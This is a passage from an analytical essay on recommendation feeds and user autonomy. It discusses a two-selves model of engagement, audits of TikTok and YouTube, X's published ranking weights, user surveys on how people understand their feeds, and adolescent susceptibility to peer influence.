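*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as two selves who share control, to explain why she stays on a feed. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If not, the reflective self, which looks ahead, decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app.

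A session has two parts. At first the reflective self is interested. Each item is worth v on average, and each costs W, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each item there is a probability q that she is still interested, so this part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her and still cost W. But she can't leave until one of them fails to appeal to the impulsive self. Each item appeals to it with probability p, which the researchers call "moreishness", so this second part lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. Altogether:

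expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

With invented values of v = 3 and W = 1, the results are as follows:

| Content | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.75, p = 0) | 4 | 8 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish (q = 0.75, p = 0.5) | 5 | 7 |
| Much more moreish (q = 0.75, p = 0.8) | 8 | 4 |
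| Extremely moreish (q = 0.75, p = 0.9) | 13 if she opens the app | −1 |

A platform that measured only session length could not distinguish the second row from the third. In both, the user views five items instead of four, but one change makes her better off and the other worse off.

In the last row, the reflective self foresees a loss, so it doesn't open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes quit abruptly. The Feed 2 case in the simpler example can therefore occur only if the user opens the app for some other reason, such as a message, or misjudges what will happen.

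Moreishness isn't always harmful in the model. If more moreish items are also more valuable to the reflective self, as with a gripping documentary, engagement and value can rise together for a while before they diverge.

In the model, the user's tastes never change. A gap between what people watch and what they want can therefore arise without the feed's influence, so finding a gap doesn't show that a feed has changed anyone's preferences. The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. This assumption makes the calculations possible, but anyone drawing conclusions about autonomy has to argue for it.

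### From the gap to autonomy

In his critique of revealed preference, *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen objected that economists used a single ranking of options to represent what a person chooses, what she wants and what is good for her, although these can differ. His main example was commitment, in which someone acts on principle even though another option would leave her better off. A woman who spends her lunch break defending refugees online may be acting from commitment, and her replies would then be poor evidence that she enjoys the argument or gains from it.

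Sen also suggested ranking the preference rankings themselves, so that a person could act on one set of preferences while wishing she had another. This is close to Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires. A man might keep watching gossip videos although he would prefer not to want them. A feed that selects videos to keep him watching serves the desire he rejects. His viewing therefore fails the endorsement test, and a platform that treats it as what he wants favors that desire over his wish not to have it.

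This argument describes a real possibility, but the surveys only partly support it. Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted Twitter to show them, not how they felt about their own desires. A football fan who plans to watch a match later doesn't want to see the score, but he doesn't want to stop being a fan. To find second-order desires, researchers would have to ask whether people wish they weren't drawn to the posts they don't want to see. The users who set time limits on their own apps are stronger evidence of such desires, because they acted to restrain themselves.

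### Whether the answers deserve more trust than the clicks

Surveys also influence the preferences people report. A person asked whether she wants angry political tweets may say no because she thinks a sensible adult would, or she may form a preference only when asked. Participants in the Twitter audit answered questions about the anger and hostility in each tweet as well as whether they wanted more like it, which may have led them to give those qualities more weight than usual.

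A general tendency to give low ratings couldn't explain the result, because the same people rated tweets from both feeds. A tendency to disapprove of angry tweets could explain it, since the algorithm chose more of them. But people who mainly wanted to look fair-minded would presumably have asked for more tweets from the other side and rejected attacks on it, and these people did neither. Their answers are therefore hard to dismiss as an attempt to look good, although people may also want to look loyal to their party.

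An answer can be worth something even if the person worked it out on the spot. Someone may have no idea where she wants to go on holiday until a friend asks, then think it over and choose well. It matters more whether she would give the same answer next week and still be content with it after living with the result. Researchers could rank people's real feeds by their answers for a month, then let them choose which feed to keep. If most gladly went back to the old one, their answers would look more like wishes about the kind of person they wanted to be.

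Like survey answers, what someone watches depends on circumstances, such as which video starts automatically and what is at the top of the screen. If that sensitivity disqualifies survey answers as evidence of what users want, it disqualifies engagement data as well.

### Weakness of will

A man decides to go to bed at eleven and watches cycling videos until midnight. Philosophers call it weakness of will when someone freely acts against their better judgement. He may regret the lost hour, but he chose to spend it that way and would have stopped at once if his daughter had called. People also stay too long at parties and put off their tax returns, and if every such lapse were a loss of autonomy, hardly anyone would be autonomous for a whole day.

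A gap between what users watch and what they say they want is not enough to infer a loss of autonomy. Much depends on whether they could have stopped, and most people probably can. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, small payments led participants to use six apps much less. The payments would probably not have worked so well if most participants had been acting under compulsion. Stopping may still be much harder for a minority, which the average would not show.

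The model of two selves supports a similar point, although its user has less control than the man with the cycling videos because she can't leave while the impulsive self is in charge. In the third row of the table above, she views on average one more item than she wants, but the whole visit is worth 7 to her. Her reflective self knew this when it decided to open the app. She would reject the last item if asked about it, but she approved of the visit that included it. A survey about individual posts would record a gap between what she viewed and what she wanted, but not her approval of the visit.

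The defence is weaker for a user who never made that bargain. Someone who opened the app to answer a message, or who underestimated how long she would stay, did not accept the extra items in advance. The gap between what she watches and what she says she wants is most troubling when it is large and she has repeatedly tried and failed to close it.

### When there is no gap

Suppose a man dislikes videos that humiliate strangers but often watches them. After a year of this, he sincerely tells a survey that he wants to see more of them. His behaviour now matches his stated preference, so a platform would count this as an improvement. But if his feed changed his mind, the two match because the feed's influence has extended to what he says he wants. In the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a feed that had moved users far from their original tastes likewise scored well when judged by their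 current ones.

Comparisons made at a single moment can't detect whether a feed has changed people's preferences. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm affects whom people follow over time, and so affects the chronological feed they used as their baseline. On X, the algorithm's choices were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats', perhaps because it suited Republicans better from the start, or perhaps because years on the platform had changed what some of them valued. Similarly, people may have chosen accounts that matched their values, or their values may have shifted to match the accounts they followed.

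What people watch and what they say they want can also diverge without any change in the feed or in their viewing. A woman who has always enjoyed an hour of videos in the evening reads a book about distraction and begins to disapprove of the habit. Her new ideal came from outside too, and she may have examined it no more carefully than her enjoyment of the videos. It would be arbitrary to treat the ideal as her real preference only because it is more respectable.

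Comparing what people watch with what they say they want is more informative when the two disagree. If a person says for months that she doesn't want what she watches, her viewing is poor evidence that she approves of it. If the two agree, she may be content with a taste that always suited her or with one that the feed produced. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know what people wanted before the feed had much time to affect them. The experiment on new users that would help explain the results on X could also help here, if researchers asked people what they wanted in the first week and again a year later. If only people with the ranked feed moved towards saying they wanted what the algorithm promoted, that would be good evidence that the feed had influenced them. It wouldn't show whether they had good reasons for their new wishes.

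## Audits of live feeds and platforms' own records

To learn how a feed treats a new user, researchers can run a sock-puppet audit. They open accounts on a real platform and use a script to watch some kinds of video and skip others, while recording what the feed offers. Because the script stays the same, any change in the feed must come from the platform or from what people are uploading.

### Divisive topics and a taste for cooking

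The most recent large audit of TikTok, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), used 68 such accounts. They ran on TikTok's website through American servers, most of them in September 2025. Nearly every account simulated an interest in one side of one topic: the flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics. On the first day, the software searched for videos on the topic and watched 25 that took the assigned side. After a day's pause, it opened the "For You" feed for up to an hour a day over 15 days.

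A language model read each video's description and a transcript of its soundtrack, then judged whether the video suited the account. The software watched suitable videos to the end, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest after a second or two. It also treated cooking videos as suitable, to provide a neutral topic for comparison.

Half of these accounts began by watching videos on both cooking and their divisive topic. Soon about 70% of the videos TikTok showed them matched their interests, but almost all of those matches were cooking videos. The other half began with the divisive topic alone and came across cooking videos only in the feed. There were eight of these accounts for each topic, and the table shows how many videos on that topic TikTok recommended to them.

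| Topic | Videos on the topic | How the feed developed |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed ahead of cooking throughout |
| Flat earth | 735 | Grew at first, but cooking led after five days |
| Vaccines | 126 | A few early on, with mostly cooking by the end |
| Climate change | 6 | Almost none from the start |

Matching videos soon made up 60 to 80% of the politics accounts' feeds. That figure seems to include cooking videos, which were about a quarter of all videos in those feeds. The share of matching videos dropped to about 20% twice in the first week, apparently because the system was trying out other material.

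Popularity alone doesn't explain the differences between topics, since the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics had similar numbers of uses. TikTok may be limiting subjects that attract misinformation, and its search page often rejected queries about climate change. But the script probably contributed too. It engaged with every cooking video, so after the feed had offered a few, the account appeared to have a strong interest in cooking. The feed hardly ever offered videos about climate change, so the account had few chances to show a continuing interest in the subject. Someone who cared about the climate and never watched cooking videos might have seen a very different feed over the same fortnight.

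Accounts that began on one side of US politics kept seeing mostly that side, with no trend in either direction. In January 2026, the researchers ran four more accounts that watched both sides equally. By their index, the share of political videos shown to these accounts that were left-leaning or critical of Donald Trump was about 85% at the start and about 90% nine days later. They suggest that news events could be responsible. They also cite an audit during the 2024 election that found TikTok favoured right-leaning videos, even for accounts that had started with left-leaning ones. Neither tendency looks like a fixed property of the system. The 2026 audit recorded only which side a video took, so a move from mild to extreme videos on the same side would not have appeared in its results.

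### How quickly audits go out of date

Several of the same researchers had already tried to repeat older TikTok audits in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025). The work took about nine person-months, partly because earlier teams had released incomplete code or none that still worked. The researchers ran their accounts in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the oldest study they were repeating.

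The older audits found that following a creator personalized the feed most. In 2025, watching a video for longer seemed to matter more. Two accounts that behaved identically saw videos whose hashtags were only 10% alike on average, compared with 35% in the earlier work. Researchers who compare just two accounts could therefore easily mistake chance for personalization.

TikTok may have changed its system, but the audit methods had changed too. Some of the earlier bots had watched the videos they were supposedly interested in for less time than other videos. Location could also seem to decide nearly everything or fairly little, depending on the measure of similarity. When Mosnar and colleagues compared hashtags strictly, accounts in different countries had roughly a tenth as much in common as accounts in the United States had with one another. When they counted two videos as similar if they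 shared any hashtag, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80 to 90% within the United States.

TikTok banned five of the accounts during the study and 15 more afterwards. The researchers then asked the company for the data it held on their accounts. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through the website. If TikTok ignored those actions, that would explain why watching appeared to matter most. The accounts in the 2026 audit also used the website, so TikTok may have responded to what they watched but not to what they liked or bookmarked. The audit's counts of recommended videos would still be correct, but they would reflect a weaker signal of interest than the researchers intended.

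### Real viewing histories

The flat-earth accounts were bots that liked flat-earth videos by the same rule from the first day to the last, so they had no preferences for TikTok to change. An audit can show that a feed narrows, or that it follows a user's behaviour, and how fast, but not whether a person with the same feed would come to doubt that the earth is round.

Researchers can instead study people by asking them to download and donate their viewing records. For *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2026), Masood, Kannan and colleagues collected records from 100 TikTok users, who saw an average of 332 videos a day. They used an AI model to turn 2.65 million of the videos into numerical descriptions, which they grouped into 100 clusters, such as videos featuring pets.

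On a typical day, TikTok users spent about half their viewing time on five clusters, although the feed had offered them more than 50. The next day, about four of those five were different. Over six months, a user's top five clusters took up only about a fifth of their viewing time. Users therefore saw a wide range of material over half a year, even though one evening's feed might have looked like a bubble.

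Some of this turnover may be due to chance. The researchers picked each day's top five clusters afterward, and a handful of long videos could put a cluster among them, so even a person whose interests never changed would have a somewhat different top five every day. The clusters reflect how videos look and sound as well as their subject. One consists of people talking into microphones, so a viewer who switched from comedians' podcasts to political ones might appear not to have changed.

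Masood and colleagues found that the ten videos shown after a like were less similar to the liked video than the ten shown before it, although many users believe that a like immediately brings more of the same. They suggest that a run of similar videos may prompt people to like one, or that the system may respond to a like by showing something different. If the first explanation is right, likes depend partly on what the feed has just shown and are not simply a record of settled taste.

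Over the months, the videos people saw had fewer likes from other users, while the time people spent watching rose. The researchers interpret this as TikTok learning each person's niche interests. The same pattern would appear if the feed had given people niche interests they didn't have before. Selection could also account for some of the rise in viewing, because the study recruited regular TikTok users, so the average excluded anyone who had grown tired of the app and left.

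Viewing logs record only what people did with the videos they got. If a woman watches ten minutes of baking videos a day in January and forty in June, her log can't show whether she developed a new taste, discovered videos that suited an existing one, or the supply of baking videos changed.

### Demand and recommendation on YouTube

The question of whether users lead recommendations or follow them has a longer history on YouTube, which critics accused in the late 2010s of drawing viewers towards extremism. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) took individuals' viewing histories from Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, and had bots watch the same videos, each for half as long as the person had. From that point, some bots went on copying the person's choices while others chose among YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule.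 The difference between the two groups is an estimate of what the person's own choices added to the recommendations.

On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real users had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest consumers of partisan material. When bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, though the home page changed more slowly. The researchers concluded that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watched mostly reflected their own preferences.

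*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys and browsing records from 1,181 Americans in 2020. A small group that had already scored high on racial and gender resentment accounted for most of the viewing of extremist channels and of the "alternative" channels that often lead to them. These viewers tended to subscribe to the channels or arrive by links from other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for the channels' videos, but subscribers did see them. The recommender therefore helped to supply a demand, even if it seldom introduced anyone to the channels.

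Both studies are good evidence that YouTube was not leading large numbers of uninterested viewers to extremism at the time. They are less informative about how other viewers became interested. A man who had watched partisan videos for years before the bots copied his history might have acquired part of that taste from YouTube's recommendations before 2019. The bots can show that he was choosing more partisan videos than YouTube was offering at that point, but not whether the feed had helped form that preference.

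Newer work examines Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief videos. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) used software to open about 2,400 videos on the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's 2024 election, and to scroll through the next 50 recommendations after each. The recommendations moved off the subject almost at once, mostly to entertainment, whether the software watched for three seconds or up to a minute. But each session began in a fresh browser with no account or history, so YouTube had only one video to go on, which is weak evidence of an interest in the subject. The result therefore describes what YouTube shows people it has no data on. The TikTok accounts that kept watching politics were still being shown it throughout two weeks.

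### Ranking formulas and leaked documents

Audits have to infer a platform's aims from what it recommends, but published code and internal documents can show what the company told its software to reward. An earlier release of X's ranking code left out the weights for each kind of engagement. X published them on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian technology site, lists the main ones:

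| Predicted action by the viewer | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying a link to the post | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending the post in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the *probability* that a particular viewer will take each action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Some people took the weights to mean that one report cancels out 468 likes, and X added a correction the next day. On average, a report is less than a thousandth as probable as a like, so predicted reports lower the average post's score by less than half as much as predicted likes raise it (234 ÷ 1,000 is 0.234, compared with 0.5 for likes).

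A reply now counts for ten likes, down from 27 in the documentation from 2023. The system still counts an angry reply in a post's favour unless the viewer also seems likely to mute, block or report. The formula now also gives explicit credit to posts that are likely to win a new follower. In the experiment on X, the algorithm seemed to keep influencing people after they switched it off, through the accounts they had followed. Nothing in the release shows why X chose the weight on following, or whether it had a similar one in 2023. Other rules have aims besides the viewer's immediate response, such as helping some authors with small followings.

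Outsiders still have to take much about the release on trust. X let external researchers train and run its scoring system beforehand, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Their success shows that the code works, but not that the same code produces everyone's feed. Elon Musk had promised in July to publish all of X's code without exception and to have third parties check it against the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). But the August release left out the systems that use Grok, X's AI model, to predict whether posts break the rules, as Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X also supplied synthetic data for experiments. Outsiders can see that a likely reply earns a post 5 points, but not which posts the live system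 predicts people will reply to.

In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts for what it called "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of bringing friends and family closer. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, reported the formula's original points from leaked internal documents: one for a like, five for a reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a significant comment. Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were making their posts more sensational in response. The company evidently misjudged how the formula would change posts, which is a reason not to infer a formula's effects on users from its stated purpose.

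*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook later cut the weight of the angry-face reaction in its ranking formula to zero, in 2020. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were no less active. This is better evidence than the weights alone, but it doesn't show whether users became any less angry.

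Most of what is known about TikTok's aims comes from a document for employees that Smith described in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021). It gave a simplified formula based on predicted likes, comments and playing time, and listed the goals of keeping users coming back and increasing the time they spend. It also included a warning that people who get too much of one kind of video become bored and close the app. The turnover in the donated viewing histories is what one would expect from a system built on that advice, but people also tire of things when no algorithm is involved.

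None of these formulas shows whether a platform gains viewing time from existing tastes, new ones or habit. Platforms are best placed to find out because they can assign users to different feeds for years, as Twitter did with its chronological group. The best-known results from that group cover what its members saw and how much they used the site, but not what they came to like.

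## What users know about their feeds

Surveys mostly ask whether people know that software ranks their feeds. The history test of autonomy depends more on whether they know how their own tastes have changed, which is much harder to study. A woman whose feed is full of kitchen renovations may know that software chose and ordered the videos, that it favours whatever she is likely to react to, and perhaps even why a particular clip appeared. She may still not know that she cared less about kitchens before the feed started showing them to her.

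### Learning that the feed leaves things out

In 2013, many people who used Facebook every day believed that it showed them everything their friends posted. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to resemble American adults in age, gender, race and income. The study ran from April to November 2013, according to Social Science Space. Participants were asked to imagine that a friend had shared a post with all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 did not know that Facebook filtered posts. If they missed a post, they thought they had scrolled too fast or not logged in often enough.

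Most of the other 15 had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than others, and some reasoned that a few hundred friends must post more than anyone could read. Longtime members didn't seem more likely to know about the filtering. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about it, probably because Facebook told them how many people each of their posts had reached.

Awareness is now much more common, at least in Britain. The *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, found that 85% of adult internet users in 2024 were aware that sites and apps use algorithms to tailor what they see, up from 81% a year earlier. Among people over 65, the figure was 78%. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because saying that one is aware of algorithms is easier than working out what would happen to Sarah's post, but that is unlikely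 to explain such a large difference.

### What people think the ranking is for

Fewer people say they understand how the software chooses posts. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey reported by Fortune (2018), 53% of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand well why their news feed included some posts and not others, and 14% said they understood it very well. A survey of 2,000 people for Cybersmile's *Forced Feed 2026* (2026) found that many felt unaware of how algorithms decide what they see, though Cybersmile campaigns for changes to feeds. MLex's *UK children increasingly rely on personalized feeds and AI, Ofcom research finds* (2026) reports that children in the UK increasingly rely on personalized feeds but have limited understanding of how they work.

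These surveys measure how well people *think* they understand their feeds. Someone could claim to understand her feed very well while wrongly believing that it puts her closest friends first. Ofcom's tests of other skills show that people can be confident in a skill they lack. In one test, which used an Instagram post of David Beckham promoting a brand of watch, 19% of online adults were confident that they could recognize advertising but failed to say that the company had paid him.

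Ofcom also asked about four ways in which companies collect data on users. Only a third of adult internet users knew of all four, with the share ranging from 19% of those aged 16 to 24 to 43% of those over 65. Awareness of the individual methods has not grown since 2018, although awareness of algorithms has. Even users who know exactly how a company tracks them may not know what it is trying to get them to do.

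For Ofcom's *Exploring how internet users navigate sensitive and harmful content* (2026), 75 adults completed tasks and answered questions in an online community, and 26 of them later joined focus groups. The study reports a perception among them that algorithms prioritise shocking or inflammatory material. The 2023 audit of Twitter found roughly the same for angry political tweets. People who hold this belief about what feeds contain may still be wrong about the reason. They may think the company wants to make them angry, when the software is only predicting replies.

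### Why one post appeared and another didn't

When people don't know why a post is missing, they may blame the wrong person. Eslami and colleagues built a tool, FeedVis, that showed each participant two columns, one with everything their friends had posted in the past week or less and the other with only what Facebook had put in their feed. Eleven of the people who hadn't known about the filtering learned they had been wrong about a friend. Seven had assumed that the friends they never saw did not post. The study's title comes from a participant who had assumed she wasn't close to another woman because that woman didn't appear in her feed.

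Users can also wrongly assume that a person whose posts appear often is posting too much. Eslami and colleagues cite research in which users blocked new mothers because they believed these women posted too many baby pictures. In fact, the pictures appeared so often because other users liked them.

A complete explanation of why a post appeared would be hard for anyone to use. At one point, Facebook's ranking used nearly 100,000 factors. Because the forecast for one user depends largely on what similar users did, much of the explanation would also concern strangers. A short explanation, such as that the user watched a similar video last week, may be accurate but still leave most of this out. People also form their own theories, and viewing histories donated by TikTok users contradict the popular theory that liking a video immediately brings more like it.

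### Regret, and buttons that do little

In Pew's 2018 survey, only 14% of Facebook users thought that ordinary users had a lot of control over what appeared in their feeds. Another Pew survey, reported in *Only one-in-ten adults think people have a lot of control*, found a similarly low figure for social media in general. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2021) links the app's design to users' sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of what one does.

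Regret about time is common too. In a survey of 7,533 UK adults in late 2025, two thirds said they sometimes spent too long on their devices, and 40% said this happened on most days, according to Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026). The question covered all use of devices, including work and messages, so it can't show how much of the regret is about feeds. People can also regret an hour of videos without knowing how it has affected their tastes.

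Platforms offer buttons for rejecting recommendations, and in 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a test of four of them on YouTube. Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* reports that volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Clicking it sent YouTube one of the four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group. In a control group, the button did nothing. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that the project covered 22,722 participants and nearly 568 million recommended videos.

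Engadget reports the share of unwanted recommendations that each kind of feedback prevented. The last column applies each share to someone who would otherwise have received 100 of them.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented | Still received, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

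Mozilla concludes that the controls don't really work. That is reasonable for the controls in the bottom two rows but too harsh for the button that blocks a channel. The volunteers were probably more annoyed with YouTube than most people, but they were randomly assigned to groups, so the comparison between groups is still fair. It is less certain which videos were unwanted. The researchers reviewed 40,000 pairs of videos in their analysis, but a video that resembles a rejected one may still be welcome. For example, someone who dislikes a badly made recipe video may want more recipes.

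YouTube may have changed its controls since then. More recent evidence from the UK is less precise, but participants in the 2026 focus groups and online tasks told Ofcom that upsetting content still appeared after they had taken steps to avoid it. They also enjoyed coming across new things unexpectedly, which a stricter filter might make less common. On X, the protection a user gets from one click on "not interested" depends on how much the click changes the system's predictions about other posts, which can't be determined from the published weights.

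Weak controls also affect what people believe about themselves. If a man clicks "not interested" on gambling videos, assumes that YouTube has adjusted his feed, and keeps seeing them, he may conclude that he wants them after all.

### People who train their feeds

Some users do more than press the buttons provided. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their behaviour to influence what an algorithm will show them later. They recruited 750 people, analysed data from 657 of them, and built a music player that let participants like, dislike, skip and replay songs. The player chose songs at random regardless of what participants did, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what the researchers told them.

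Half the participants were told that they would get personal recommendations at the end. The rest were told only that the study was about what music people in general like. After a five-minute warm-up, some participants were told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. Others were told the same about dwell time, and a third group received no new information. Everyone then listened for another five minutes.

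People who thought likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought dwell time mattered. Participants who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, and skipped three more within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening to train the algorithm faster. People over 35 adjusted their behaviour as well as younger ones.

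Cen and colleagues found that people who were told about dwell time used likes and dislikes *less* than those who were told nothing, although their instructions did not mention either button. This suggests that participants were not simply doing what the instructions hinted. Another result is harder to reconcile with long-term planning. If people rate songs to improve their own recommendations, information about what the algorithm tracks should most affect those who expect recommendations. The researchers found no strong evidence that it did. Some participants may just have been trying to make their tastes clear to the algorithm, without thinking about what they would get in return.

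Participants gave clearer examples of planning in the follow-up survey. One person hated a Blink-182 song in the experiment but gave it a like to get more punk. Others browse in private mode, keep several YouTube accounts, or leave songs they enjoy unrated so that similar ones don't flood their feed. About 47% of participants described deliberately steering the algorithms they use in everyday life, while 28% did not and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its results varied considerably between attempts, and because the question suggested examples.

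To steer a feed, users need a theory of how its algorithm works. Cen and colleagues did not test whether people's theories about real platforms were right, and such theories can easily be wrong. For example, gaps in TikTok's records suggest that it may ignore likes made on its website. If it does, users can't train their feeds by liking videos there.

Steering also complicates the idea that behaviour reveals preferences, since the platform recorded a like for a song that the listener hated. It shows that some people care about how their tastes will develop as well as what they see next. One participant resisted being typecast because "what I like today might not be what I will like tomorrow." But people can also steer towards tastes that the feed gave them. The woman with the kitchen videos, for example, may skilfully train her feed to show her better kitchens.

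### Noticing a change in one's own taste

A person can't tell how a feed has changed her interests unless she knows what she used to like, and people tend to remember their earlier attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. If the change was gradual, she may not have noticed it happening. When asked whether her feed has changed her interests, she may sincerely answer that she has always liked the things she likes now.

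Even a user with a perfect memory couldn't tell how her feed had changed her tastes, because she would also have to know what she would like now if she had never used it. Her interest in kitchens, for example, might have come from her sister's renovation that year. FeedVis could show people the posts Facebook had hidden from them, but it couldn't show them what they would have come to like after five years of reading a feed that included those posts. They judged the hidden posts with the tastes they already had. On average, they moved only 17% of the posts in a sample between "shown" and "hidden", which might mean that Facebook had chosen well, or partly that they had grown used to its choices.

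People may also overestimate the feed's influence. Someone who has read a lot about algorithms might attribute her interest in running to TikTok when it actually came from a colleague. Greater awareness of ranking could therefore make people more willing to say that a feed has changed them without making them better at telling whether it has.

Researchers could measure how accurately people, as a group, judge their feed's effect on their interests. Suppose new users rate their interest in true crime at 30 out of 100 on average, and half of them get a ranked feed and half a chronological one. A year later, the average is 45 with the ranked feed and 35 with the chronological one, so the ranked feed has added about 10 points. If people with the ranked feed remember starting at 40 and think the feed added 2 points, they have underestimated both how much their interest grew and how much the feed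 contributed. One of them could still be right that the feed had no effect on her.

### Whether informed users would object

The FeedVis interviews come closest to showing how people react when they learn more about their feeds. Nineteen of the 40 participants were dissatisfied or angry when they saw what Facebook had hidden. As they looked through the hidden posts, many found that these were birthday messages and other exchanges that didn't concern them, and 21 came to appreciate the filtering during the study. A survey would therefore have found far more opposition at the start of the study than at the end.

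Two to six months after the study, the researchers emailed all 40 participants, and 30 replied. Twenty-four said they were at least as satisfied with the news feed as before the study, and six said they were less satisfied. Even if all ten who didn't reply had become less satisfied, most participants would not have. Twenty-one had begun to manipulate what they saw, for instance by switching to the most recent posts or being choosier about what they liked.

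Users can be satisfied with a feed without approving of its influence. One participant compared himself or herself to a mouse in an experiment but accepted this in exchange for a free service. Nine thought it was not Facebook's place to decide what they should see, whatever they thought of its choices. Another stopped using the site because she felt it had lied to her, an objection to the secrecy that would hold even if every hidden post had been dull. All of them had learned that Facebook filtered their friends' posts, not that it had altered what they liked, so their reactions are weak evidence of how they would respond to learning that it had.

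In Ofcom's data, people over 65 know most about how companies collect personal information, and 39% of them reject its collection under any circumstances, compared with 8% of 16- to 24-year-olds. Their knowledge may explain the difference, but older people also use far fewer of these companies' services, so they have less to lose by objecting, and most of them formed their views on privacy before feeds existed. Researchers could separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of age by telling a random half of a sample how the ranking works, then asking everyone the same questions straight away and some months later.

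Even that experiment would only measure what people think of a process described in general terms. A man who tells a survey that he would hate software to change his tastes may be imagining something sinister, and might not mind learning that this was how he came to love chess. Someone who doesn't mind the general idea might be appalled to discover that two years of clips had made him contemptuous of his neighbours. Their survey answers would be honest but would not predict what they would say about their own cases.

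## Adolescents whose tastes form on feeds

An adult who wonders whether a feed has changed her can try to remember what she liked before she joined. Such memories are less useful to someone who joined at nine, because her interests and her ideas about herself would have changed a great deal over the next few years anyway. Psychologists have measured some of these changes in adolescents, and their results suggest why a feed might influence a fourteen-year-old more than a forty-year-old.

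### Calm reasoning and restraint

Teenagers can reason like adults some years before they have adult self-restraint. For *Are Adolescents Less Mature Than Adults?* (2009), the psychologist Laurence Steinberg and his colleagues tested 935 people aged 10 to 30. On tests of memory and verbal fluency, 16-year-olds did about as well as adults. But scores for impulsiveness, thrill-seeking, attention to the future and resistance to pressure from friends kept improving into the twenties. In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues found a similar gap among more than 5,000 people in 11 countries.

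Psychologists call thinking "cold" when a person has time and nobody is pressing her, and "hot" when she is excited, upset or among friends. A 16-year-old may discuss an operation with her doctor as sensibly as her mother would, but stay up until 2 a.m. because all her friends are commenting on the same video. These age differences are averages, and plenty of 15-year-olds have more self-control than some 30-year-olds.

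This seems to be partly because the appetite for excitement grows faster than the ability to control it. In another 11-country study, Steinberg and colleagues found that sensation seeking peaked at about 19, while self-regulation levelled off only in the mid-twenties.

Adolescents and adults differ more in risk-taking when peers are present. In *Peer Influence on Risk Taking, Risk Preference, and Risky Decision Making in Adolescence and Adulthood*, Gardner and Steinberg (2005) had 306 people play a driving game in which going further earned more points but risked a crash. Some played alone and others with two people of their own age present. Having peers there made 13- to 16-year-olds take many more risks but had little effect on people over 24.

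On social media, the number of likes on a photograph can influence teenagers much as friends in the room would. For *The Power of the Like in Adolescence* (2016), Sherman, Payton and colleagues scanned the brains of 32 teenagers while showing them a simulated Instagram feed with made-up like counts. Participants were more likely to like a photograph if it appeared to have many likes, and brain regions involved in processing rewards were more active when they saw it. As with the displayed star ratings that pulled adults' ratings towards them, this doesn't show that the teenagers came to enjoy such pictures more, since they may have pressed the button to fit in.

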